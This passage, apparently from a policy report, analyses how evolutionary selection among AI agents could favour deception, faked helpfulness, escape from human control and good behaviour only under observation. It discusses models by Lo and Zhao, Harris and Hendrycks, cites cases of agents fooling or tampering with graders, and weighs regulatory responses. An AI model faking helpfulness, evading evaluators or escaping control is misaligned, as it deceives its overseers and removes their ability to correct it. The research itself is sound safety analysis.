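High fitness means that humans have given a program's successors a lot of computing power, and they may have been wrong to do so. Harris considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two parts:

fitness = contribution from real usefulness + contribution from deceiving evaluators

If both parts have an upper limit, locking is in place, and programs can approach both limits at once, selection drives both parts to their maximum, so the population becomes as useful as possible and as deceptive as evaluators will reward.

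Suppose usefulness can add up to 1.5 to a program's fitness and deception up to 0.5. A program that is both fully useful and fully deceptive has a fitness of 2, compared with 1.5 for an honest program that is just as useful. The ratio of deceptive to honest programs then grows by a third each generation, so deceptive programs go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 32 generations. If deceiving people made a program less useful, so that usefulness added only 1.2, the deceptive program's fitness would be 1.7, still higher than the honest program's 1.5.

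This result assumes that deception never reduces fitness on balance. If evaluators gave no computing power to programs they caught deceiving them, the program with a fitness of 2 would lose its advantage once they caught it more than a quarter of the time. The important unknowns are therefore how often people detect deception and how they respond. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions. The agents learned to win more contracts by misrepresenting their abilities. They learned this individually rather than through selection among agents, but the experiment shows that a market can reward deception.

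Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, so that programs gain nothing by charming a judge. He acknowledges that programs may still find ways to score well without doing what the test was meant to measure. In the arithmetic market that charged for tokens, the criterion was entirely objective and agents did not need to deceive anyone, but they still became useless at arithmetic. Hidden test data can reduce gaming, as it seems to have done in AIDE², but many things people want from an agent, such as tact or good legal advice, have no automatic test.

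The programs in Harris's model also cannot communicate, combine their code or change their designs in response to what humans do. The model therefore does not cover a program that studies its evaluators before designing a successor.

### Helping humans as insurance

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, published in November 2026 by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, examines Hendrycks's doubts about reciprocity. Lo and Zhao, who also developed the earlier model of learning and selection, take up Samuel Butler's suggestion that machines might treat people kindly because the machines would depend on them. They find that dependence is not enough. If a lineage helps people become richer or more numerous, rival lineages that contributed nothing share the benefit. Helping spreads only if people give more support to the lineages that help.

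In the model, a lineage consists of many copies of an AI that share weights and infrastructure. In each generation, a copy either puts all its resources into replication or spends a fraction c of them on a service to humans. Lo and Zhao call the service "aligned" behaviour, whatever the AI's internal goals are. With probability p, a shock such as a fault in the shared weights hits every copy at once, and people have to restore the lineage. The probability that they restore a copy is s if it helped them and 1 − s if it did not, where s is the probability that people direct their help correctly.

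| | Offspring after a shock | Offspring in a normal generation |
|---|---|---|
| Copy that helps humans | s × H + A | m × (1 − c) |
| Copy that does not | (1 − s) × H + A | m |

H is the number of offspring a copy gains when people restore it, A is the number it can produce after a shock without their help, and m is the normal number of offspring. Helping somewhat reduces a lineage's growth in most generations but protects it in the bad ones.

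A lineage can grow fastest when only some of its copies help. Suppose shocks occur in 5% of generations, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, people never misdirect their help, and the lineage cannot restore itself. If no copies helped, the first shock would wipe out the lineage. If all copies helped, the lineage would come through each shock twice as large as one in which half helped, but it would grow about 5% less in every normal generation. Over the long run, the lineage in which half the copies help grows fastest.

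If people only restore copies and give no other reward, the share of copies that help in the fastest-growing lineage is:

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(A/H)/(2s − 1)

Values below zero count as zero, and values above one count as one. The first term is the value of helping as insurance. The second is the loss from people restoring copies that did not help, and the third is the loss from the lineage's ability to restore itself. With shocks in 2% of generations and a cost of 10%, the formula gives:

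| How often people direct help correctly | AI cannot restore itself | AI's own capacity is 10% of humans' |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% |
| 95% | 15% | 4% |
| 90% | 8% | 0% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |

If the AI cannot restore itself, people must direct their help correctly more than 85.5% of the time for selection to favour any helping. Even if people never make a mistake, helping disappears once the AI's own capacity reaches about a fifth of theirs. Hendrycks expected reciprocity to fail once AIs no longer needed humans, but in this example it fails well before then.

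Ordinary rewards make the outlook much better. If people also give a copy that they support extra resources in normal generations, worth a fraction B of its usual yield, selection favours helping in every copy when:

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with the accuracy of human support in place of relatedness. If people are right 90% of the time and helping reduces an AI's fitness by 10%, a fitness reward of 12.5% is enough for selection to favour helping, even if shocks are rare. Cowen's first assumption, that people reproduce the AIs that please them, would also lead selection to favour helping if what pleased people was good for them.

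### How the conditions can break down

Lo and Zhao show two ways the AI's dependence on people can weaken. In one, a lineage invests in its own means of recovery instead of helping humans. If people are right 95% of the time and helping takes 10% of the lineage's resources, each unit of resources used for helping provides protection worth nine units of human restoration capacity. Once a unit invested in its own recovery provides more protection than that, the fastest-growing lineage puts all of these resources into recovery.

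Dependence can also weaken without any new technology. If people can restore only a limited number of copies, less help is available for each copy as the AI population grows. In the table above, with perfect accuracy and an AI capacity of 10%, selection favours helping in 10% of copies. Doubling the AI population would halve the human help available per copy and reduce that share to 0.4%.

The people who direct support accurately may also stop doing so. Finding out which agents are helpful takes effort, but everyone benefits if that effort makes agents more helpful. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and people tend to leave the work of providing it to others. In the case with an 85.5% threshold, if careful people never made a mistake and the rest chose at random, more than 71% of people would have to be careful before selection favoured any helping. If careful people gain nothing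 extra from their effort, selection among humans eliminates them.

Lo and Zhao model this by having careful and careless people leave different numbers of descendants. The model is hard to take literally, because habits and institutions change much faster than human populations evolve. But the incentive to free-ride does not depend on descendants. If one hospital pays for a thorough audit before renewing its AI agent, other hospitals benefit from the pressure this puts on the agent's developer without paying anything. If they can read the audit, they also have less reason to commission their own.

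Even if selection favours some helping, there may not be enough of it for people to thrive. In the model, helpful AI raises human population growth and unhelpful AI lowers it, and both effects grow as AI becomes more abundant. If each helpful copy does as much good as each unhelpful copy does harm, and AI's influence can grow without limit, at least half the copies must help for humans to survive in the long run. At most 20% of copies help in the table above.

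When an AI population could grow without human help, the outcome sometimes depended on chance. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with shocks at random times. In 52% of them, helping rose above the level humans needed within ten human generations. Early shocks made this more likely because they held back the AI population while the human population grew. An AI population that could not restore itself without humans never drove them to extinction, because its ability to recover shrank as the human population fell.

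### Why stronger penalties can favour faking

People can also penalise AIs that do not help, for example by refusing to deploy them. Lo and Zhao compare four types of AI under a penalty that removes a fraction π of the offspring of any AI that fails an evaluation. The evaluation gives the wrong result with probability e.

| Type | Behaviour | Growth as a fraction of m |
|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | Does not help and risks the penalty | 1 − (1 − e) × π |
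| Compliant | Helps at a cost c, but sometimes fails the evaluation by mistake | (1 − c) × (1 − e × π) |
| Display | Does not help, but pays to appear helpful | 1 − cost of faking |
| Escape | Pays to replicate outside human control | 1 − cost of escaping |

If helping costs 10%, faking 15% and escaping 20%, and the evaluation is wrong 10% of the time, growth is as follows:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Fastest |
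|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Display |

A 10% penalty is too weak to make helping worthwhile. A 90% penalty eliminates self-directed AIs, but it also punishes compliant AIs that fail by mistake, while AIs that fake helpfulness escape it. Compliant AIs increase fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

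The problem comes more from errors in the evaluation than from the penalty. If the error rate fell from 10% to 5%, no penalty would be too strong. But if faking took less effort than helping, no penalty would favour compliance. In the model, evaluators never catch fakers. If they caught some, stronger penalties would hurt fakers too.

Lo and Zhao cite two cases of similar behaviour. In 2025, Baker and colleagues found that strongly penalising a model for misbehaviour in its visible reasoning led it to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, many of the actions taken by roughly 1,200 agents were aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 agents took part in the intrusion into Hugging Face. These cases show that AIs can fake and escape, but not how much either behaviour disadvantages them or whether selection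 would spread it.

### How long selection would take

Most of these results describe where a population ends up, and it may take a long time to get there. Lo and Zhao derive a lower limit on the average time a rare type needs to catch up with a common one:

generations ≥ ln(initial ratio of common to rare) / (difference in growth rates)

In the example where it is best for half the copies to help, a lineage in which half help has a growth rate only 0.017 per generation higher than one in which all help. If the first lineage started a thousand times smaller than the second, it would need at least 413 generations on average to catch up. At one generation every six months, that is more than 200 years.

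Lo and Zhao also simulated what happens after people stop enforcing the penalties and rewards that had made most copies helpful. With 50 AI generations to one human generation, at least 87% of AI behaviour was still helpful on average during the first human generation. In the long run, selection favoured helpful shares of 48%, 20% and 38% in the three cases they tried. A typical run took 600 to 2,200 AI generations to come close to these values, or about 300 to 1,100 years at two generations a year.

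Change is much faster if people do not distinguish between helpful and unhelpful AIs at all. If helping reduces reproduction by 5% per generation, then over 50 generations (25 years) without shocks, a lineage that always helps shrinks about thirteenfold relative to one that never helps. If the two lineages started with equal numbers, the helpful one would fall to 7% of their combined population.

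These times assume that a generation is a full cycle of training and deployment. Selection among prompts or memories could be much faster. The delay gives people time to respond, but it could also mislead them, because a population of AIs could look safe for decades after selection had begun to favour a less safe kind.

### What experiments have found

In the artificial-life experiment Tierra, selection favoured exploitation. The ecologist Thomas Ray started it around 1990 with a self-copying program of 80 instructions. Parasites of about 45 instructions soon evolved. They had no copying code of their own and used their neighbours' instead, and they were quicker to copy because they were shorter. Resistant hosts evolved next, followed by programs that exploited the parasites. The parasites could not replace their hosts completely because they needed hosts to reproduce, much as AIs in Lo and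 Zhao's model cannot eliminate the humans they depend on.

Whether selection favours exploitation can depend on small details of how programs reproduce. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) includes a simple model in which programs meet at random and either cooperate or defect, and pairs of defectors lose energy. Defectors have an immediate advantage if the energy they gain from an encounter helps them reproduce. If energy before the encounter decides who reproduces, that advantage disappears and cooperation takes over. Cooperation also takes over if programs reproduce before they interact, because each then meets its own copy. This last case is close to kin selection and suggests that AI agents may cooperate more readily when they work mainly with copies of themselves.

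The best-known early experiment with language models is the giving game in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024). Recipients got twice the amount given, and new agents learned from the more successful half of the previous generation. No two of the twelve agents met more than once, so a giver could benefit only through indirect reciprocity, by gaining a reputation for generosity.

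Cooperation rose substantially in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Cooperation rose only weakly with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o. Claude's gains were smaller when agents saw less of one another's history, as one would expect if reputation was responsible.

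Selection was probably not the only cause. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models also responded differently when agents could punish others by spending resources to take resources from them. Claude's average results improved, but Gemini's became much worse because its agents punished each other in 14% of encounters.

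All these models are now old, and the later simulation by Willis and colleagues, in which selfish instructions usually won out, was less encouraging.

None of these experiments tests whether AIs would cooperate with people. Hendrycks expects AIs to cooperate with one another and fears that they will do so at people's expense. Vallinder and Hughes similarly point out that nobody would want agents representing competing firms to cooperate in fixing prices. An experiment closer to Hendrycks's concern would let human participants support or abandon agents and measure whether helpful agents spread.

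### Assumptions that nobody has measured

The mathematics in these models is sound, but the conclusions about AI depend on quantities that are still unknown:

| Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Selfish agents outcompete helpful ones (Hendrycks) | How much selfishness helps an agent spread after people respond to it |
| Selection favours deception (Harris) | How often evaluators detect deception, and how much computing power they then withdraw |
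| Fitness approaches its maximum (Harris) | Whether fitness has an upper limit and every program leaves locked copies |
| Helping humans works as insurance (Lo and Zhao) | How often failures hit a whole lineage, and who repairs the damage |
| Strong penalties favour faking (Lo and Zhao) | What it costs an AI to comply, fake or escape, and how often evaluations are wrong |

Lo and Zhao could not estimate how often the shared failures their model requires occur, because there is no record of any, so they drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. When there were no rewards in normal generations and AIs could not restore themselves, selection favoured enough helping for human survival in 2.4% of the combinations. More favourable ranges for four of the quantities raised this to 99.7%. With the original ranges, adding a reward worth 20% of an AI's normal yield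 raised the share from 2.4% to 36%. They warn that these percentages are not probabilities of what will happen.

The insurance argument also depends on copies in a lineage acting independently, so that some help while others do not. But copies with the same weights may well behave alike. Lo and Zhao show that if all copies in a lineage act together, selection favours either helping in every generation or never helping. With shocks in 2% of generations, a 10% penalty for helping and perfect accuracy, helping then disappears once the AI's own ability to recover exceeds 0.6% of what people can provide, compared with about 20% if the copies act independently.

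## Can selection be kept weak, and at what cost?

People can keep selection among AI agents weak by slowing adaptation, reducing the variety of agents or easing competition. They can also change what selection favours without weakening it, for example by fining companies whose agents mislead customers. Most published proposals combine the two approaches.

In the market with a hundred companies, the curt agent A starts with half the market and reaches 91% after two years, because the ratio of its share to agent B's grows by 10% a month. If companies could switch only once a quarter, with the same 10% gain each time, A's takeover would be delayed and it would reach 68% in that time. A fine on curt agents could reverse the takeover. If it made the ratio shrink by 5% a month, A would fall to 23%. But the fine helps customers only if the regulator measures curtness accurately. If it uses the length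 of a call, agents that pad their calls with small talk will spread.

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews and limits on copying | Generations per year | Good changes also come later |
| Fewer lineages, approval of variants | Heritable variation | Shared failures |
| Licences, treaties, a single authority | How much agents gain from being competitive | Concentrated power |
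| Liability, tests for deception | Which traits help an agent spread | Agents may satisfy the test and nothing more |

### Checks between generations

In their April 2026 paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry propose to gate replication, treat model variants as genetic material and reshape selection so that it works against deception, according to the abstract on The Living Library. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, people would have to approve every deployment, including any attempt by an agent to host itself, and reviewers would trace the origins of merged models and adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model). The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that the researchers want central human control of reproduction to be "absolute and complete", because imperfect control favours whatever escapes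 it.

Requiring approval for every copy would keep AI in the breeder scenario, but it would not necessarily make selection weak. Suppose a regulator allows 100 new deployments a week in a population of 10,000 agents. The population can change by only about 1% a week, but if 80% of applicants want agent A, 80% of the new deployments will still be agent A.

If every new version had to wait six months for approval, fewer variants would appear, but customers could still switch between the approved ones. A's share would rise from 50% to 76% even in a year with no new releases. If changes to prompts and memory needed no review, developers would also have a reason to make their changes there.

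Rana and Singh try to close this second gap by assessing the whole system around a model. They would check for five properties:

- the ability to create new instances without human involvement
- prompts, memories, tools or code that persist from one version to the next
- ways of producing variants, such as rewriting or merging
- pressures that favour some variants, such as rewards or market performance
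- access to browsers, cloud resources, robots or other parts of the outside world

Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep records of each lineage, sign every variant and be able to revoke it. Their rules would also bar developers from letting an agent acquire cloud computing on its own or deploy itself unsupervised. They call for measurable thresholds, but most of their rules are prohibitions without numbers, so a regulator would still have to decide how much persistence or variation is too much.

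*Robot Evolution* (2021) describes what complete control would involve for physical machines. Robots could reproduce only in one or a few centres, and each centre could count its robots, limit daily production, test new robots before release and use a kill switch to stop reproduction. This is feasible because a robot needs a factory. The nearest equivalent for software is a large data centre. The biggest models need one, but a prompt does not.

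Competition works against all of these checks. A developer that accepts them when its rivals don't gives those rivals time to overtake it, and even if a rule binds everyone, those who evade it gain an advantage. A prompt that spreads weekly through an unregulated channel goes through 13 rounds of copying between quarterly reviews.

### Fewer kinds of agent

Approving variants would take a lot of work. If reviewers spent one hour on each of the 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues studied, they would need about 930 working years. A regulator would probably have to review only the most widely used models, or let developers offer only a few.

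Fewer kinds of agent would mean more shared failures. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per year of a fault that disables every copy, and a hundred hospitals either all use one agent or divide themselves equally among ten. On average, one hospital a year loses its agent in both cases. With ten agents there is about a 10% chance that some hospitals are affected, but the others can usually take their patients, whereas a single agent carries a 1% chance that all hundred hospitals lose it at once. Hendrycks notes that this weakness of clones is one reason sexual reproduction is so common.

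One advantage of having few agents is that testers can examine each more thoroughly. If concentrated testing cut the risk of a disabling fault from 1% to 0.1%, a single agent would cause a tenth as many failures on average. The ten agents would also protect hospitals less than calculated, because models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes.

Reducing the number of agents also makes the outcome depend more on chance. By the Moran formula, a new variant that spreads 10% more slowly than its rivals has a 16% chance of taking over a population of five, compared with about three in a million in a population of a hundred. When selection is too weak to spread harmful traits, it may also fail to remove them.

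### Changing what is rewarded

Tests and penalties redirect selection towards whatever the tests measure. Hendrycks gives the example of Volkswagen, which installed software that lowered its cars' emissions only during official tests. He also cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who explains that thousands of generations of punishment have not removed aggression from humans because aggressive people often restrain themselves when they might be caught, and so still pass on the tendency.

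An agent that behaves well only under observation would escape selection in the same way. In the model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, strong penalties can favour agents that fake helpfulness. Once the controls end, these agents no longer appear helpful, although their behaviour has not changed.

Even genuine helpfulness may not last if nothing else rewards it, so Lo and Zhao stress that people need to start rewarding helpful AIs while they still control deployment. If they start only after a helpful lineage has shrunk thirteenfold relative to a rival, and the new rewards give it a 1% advantage, it needs 258 generations to recover, or 129 years at two generations a year. If the lineage has died out, selection cannot bring it back. Developers could cheaply reduce the risk of permanent loss by keeping copies of older, more helpful versions.

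### Liability, licences and treaties

Liability redirects selection more than it slows competition. Harmful agents are less profitable for a developer that has to pay for the harm they cause. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt revised product liability rules that explicitly cover software. Such rules work best when a victim can identify the harm and the product that caused it.

Licensing can limit who competes. Hendrycks wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, where an American agency approves new aircraft and any later changes to them. Many aviation rules followed fatal crashes, but Hendrycks argues that AI rules should come before the disasters. He also wants companies and states to cooperate on a scale that would "extinguish competitive pressures", and points to treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that rivals can agree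 to limit risks.

An agreement can fail even if most developers keep to it. Suppose developers with 90% of the market accept a costly safety rule and the rest refuse. If the ratio of the outsiders' share to everyone else's grows by 10% a quarter, the outsiders will have 19% of the market after two years and 43% after five. The agreement's members therefore need a way to remove the outsiders' advantage, such as closing their own markets to outsiders.

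Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The Commission can stop a model from spreading through legal sales in a large market, but it cannot recall weights already downloaded or stop the model from spreading elsewhere. The law also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

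Treaties are most likely to break down when the stakes are highest. Hendrycks imagines leaders who are certain to lose a war unless they give their AI weapons more autonomy, and who think doing so carries a 10% risk of losing control. They may well accept that risk, even if every government would prefer a world in which nobody did.

Reducing competition has drawbacks even when it weakens selection. Licences protect the companies that hold them, and an agreement among developers to delay products may break competition law. Competition also favours some traits that people want. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that the pressure to release new models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. If that is right, a developer protected from competition might put less effort into making its agents reliable.

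### AIs that restrain other AIs

Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a group of AIs that join forces, with human help, to stop any one AI from exploiting the others or seizing control. The idea comes from Boehm's account of how early human groups resisted tyrants. In that account, weapons let a weak person threaten a strong one, and many people together could overpower anyone who tried to dominate them. Hendrycks argues that the technical means for AIs to cooperate openly would need to exist early, because unsafe design choices are hard to undo later.

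A group of AIs can restrain a member only if no member is stronger than the rest combined. If three AIs control 40%, 30% and 30% of the available computing power, the two smaller ones can hold back the largest, but they cannot if it controls 60%. The AIs might also collude against people. Hendrycks therefore wants humans to remain part of the group, with people and AIs depending on each other as coral and algae do, but he admits that people may have little to offer advanced AIs. Designers could make AIs depend on human wellbeing, though he expects selection to eventually favor AIs that escape this artificial dependence.

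This proposal conflicts with measures that reduce variety. If all the guards are copies of one model, whatever corrupts one may corrupt them all. A useful Leviathan would need AIs that agree on what to prevent but have different faults.

Boudry rejects most of Hendrycks's argument but reaches a similar conclusion about defence. He writes that if some AIs ever start reproducing in the wild, people will need docile AIs to hunt them down.

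Hendrycks also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's influence over which AIs spread. Withholding rights would be a moral problem if some AIs turn out to have interests that matter. Hendrycks proposes not building AIs that can suffer, but this requires knowing how to tell which AIs can.

### How much precaution?

Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues base their call for immediate regulation on this precautionary principle, but they also demand that policy address the worst outcome experts consider possible. That demand is stricter than the principle because it does not require the measures to be cost-effective.

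Boudry's objection is strongest against this stricter version. He argues that excessive caution about nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution, and that opposition to Golden Rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, led to tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. A ban on a useful AI system could similarly cause deaths that nobody would count. However, both examples concern technologies whose worst accidents left society intact, and he accepts that this may not be true of AI.

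The dispute matters less for narrow measures than for broad ones. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could seriously endanger society. The ban would give up little, since few customers need an agent that copies itself without permission. A rule that delayed every new model by a year would give up far more, and its supporters would have to show that the delay was worth it.

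### Bostrom's single coordinating power

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which minds can copy and redesign themselves. Some devote part of their resources to things people value, such as play, art and friendship, while others use everything for work and reproduction. If these pleasures bring no competitive advantage, the second kind takes over. In a bleaker version, minds replace their own parts with more efficient modules until nobody is left who experiences anything.

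No individual or country can prevent this alone, because anyone who keeps a way of life that takes extra resources falls behind. Bostrom concluded that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. It could tax purely competitive activities and subsidise the ones people value. In this report's terms, a singleton would mainly redirect selection, and it would end competition only at the top. It could be a democratic world government rather than a dictatorship, and it could permit great variety beneath it.

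In a 2012 blog post, *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Carl Shulman argued that colonists who value happiness could keep pace with rivals who do not, because settling a new region would use only a small part of its resources and they could enjoy the rest later. Selection against happiness would then be weak even without central control. The argument is less reassuring where rivals can take one another's resources, since colonists who save resources for later might lose them.

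The more obvious worry is that a bad singleton would have no rivals to replace it. Citizens can leave a badly run country, and other countries can learn from its mistakes, but a world authority removes both safeguards. Bostrom's remedy therefore avoids a gradual loss of what people value but introduces some chance of losing it all at once.

A central authority must also remain able to act. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao model people who either maintain skills that do not depend on AI or rely on AI entirely. Independence reduces people's growth in normal times but protects them when AI systems fail. Selection favours independence in a share of people equal to the probability of such a failure per human generation, divided by the reduction in growth that independence causes. The penalty people can impose on unhelpful AIs is proportional to this share.

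Suppose independence reduces a person's fitness by 30%, helping humans reduces an AI's fitness by 20%, and a fully independent population could reduce the fitness of unhelpful AIs by 50%. At least 40% of people must then stay independent for this penalty to outweigh the AI's loss from helping. With 50 AI generations per human generation and a 1% chance of failure in each, selection favours independence for everyone. If the chance of failure falls to 0.2%, the independent share drops to 32% and the penalty to 16%, which is less than the loss from helping. People can lose control this way without anyone deciding to give it up. As with human targeting of support, the model's use of human reproduction is hard to take literally. But an organisation can easily let its backup skills lapse when it hardly ever needs them.

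### Hanson's dream time

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that weak selection can last. In *This is the Dream Time* (2009), he points out that most of our ancestors lived near subsistence, where serious mistakes soon left them with fewer descendants. In recent centuries wealth has grown faster than population, so people can keep beliefs and habits that don't help them survive or reproduce.

Hanson expects this abundance to end. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10^3000, but our galaxy contains only about 10^70 atoms. Meanwhile, some groups have far more children than average. Hanson argues that unless strong central controls prevent it, population will eventually catch up with wealth, and selection will be strict again. AI agents could reach that point much sooner than people because they can be copied so quickly. A developer with generous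 investors can afford to offer a careful but less profitable agent, but may have to drop it when money runs short.

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Paul Christiano questioned whether strict selection must destroy good values. He argued that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to compete effectively now, whatever they plan to do later. Selection would then favour patience without favouring selfishness. The argument works for values about outcomes but not for a refusal to lie when lying wins customers, because an agent cannot postpone its honesty until the competition is over.

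Hanson has since argued that weak selection is itself dangerous. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), he wrote that the world's cultures have become more alike and rarely face the famines, wars and plagues that once eliminated dysfunctional ones. Their values keep changing, but little now corrects harmful changes. People who weakened selection among AI agents would face the same problem and need another way to find and remove bad agents.

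### Preserving values by error correction

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give a reason to think that weak selection could last. Institutions today have to pass their values on to new people, who may interpret them differently. An institution run by artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual work people can) could store its values digitally and correct any copy that differed from the others. It could also keep copies of whole minds and consult them when a rule was unclear. If such an institution were powerful enough to defeat any challenger, they argue, it could pursue almost any goals for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

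Error correction is effective because failures become rarer very quickly as copies are added. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupt in a year, and every year the institution restores all copies to the majority version. With three copies, a majority will be corrupt about once in 3,400 years. With eleven, that will happen about once in two billion years. This assumes that copies fail independently. Eleven copies are no safer than one if a single faulty update or attacker can reach all of them.

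This method would stop selection inside the institution by removing the variation that selection needs. It would not protect the institution from rivals that kept adapting, so Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution has overwhelming power. They therefore explain how selection could stay weak after competition has ended, but not how anyone could end competition safely.

Another difficulty, raised in Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016), is that complex software tends to become harder to adapt as it ages. A system can keep its values intact and still become unable to cope with the world around it. An institution without rivals might last a long time in this state, since nobody could exploit its inefficiency.

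Even if lock-in is feasible, as Finnveden and colleagues claim, it may not be desirable. Hendrycks warns that if advanced AI had arrived in the 1960s, its objectives would have reflected the racist, sexist and anti-gay views common then. Reliable error correction would have preserved those objectives too.
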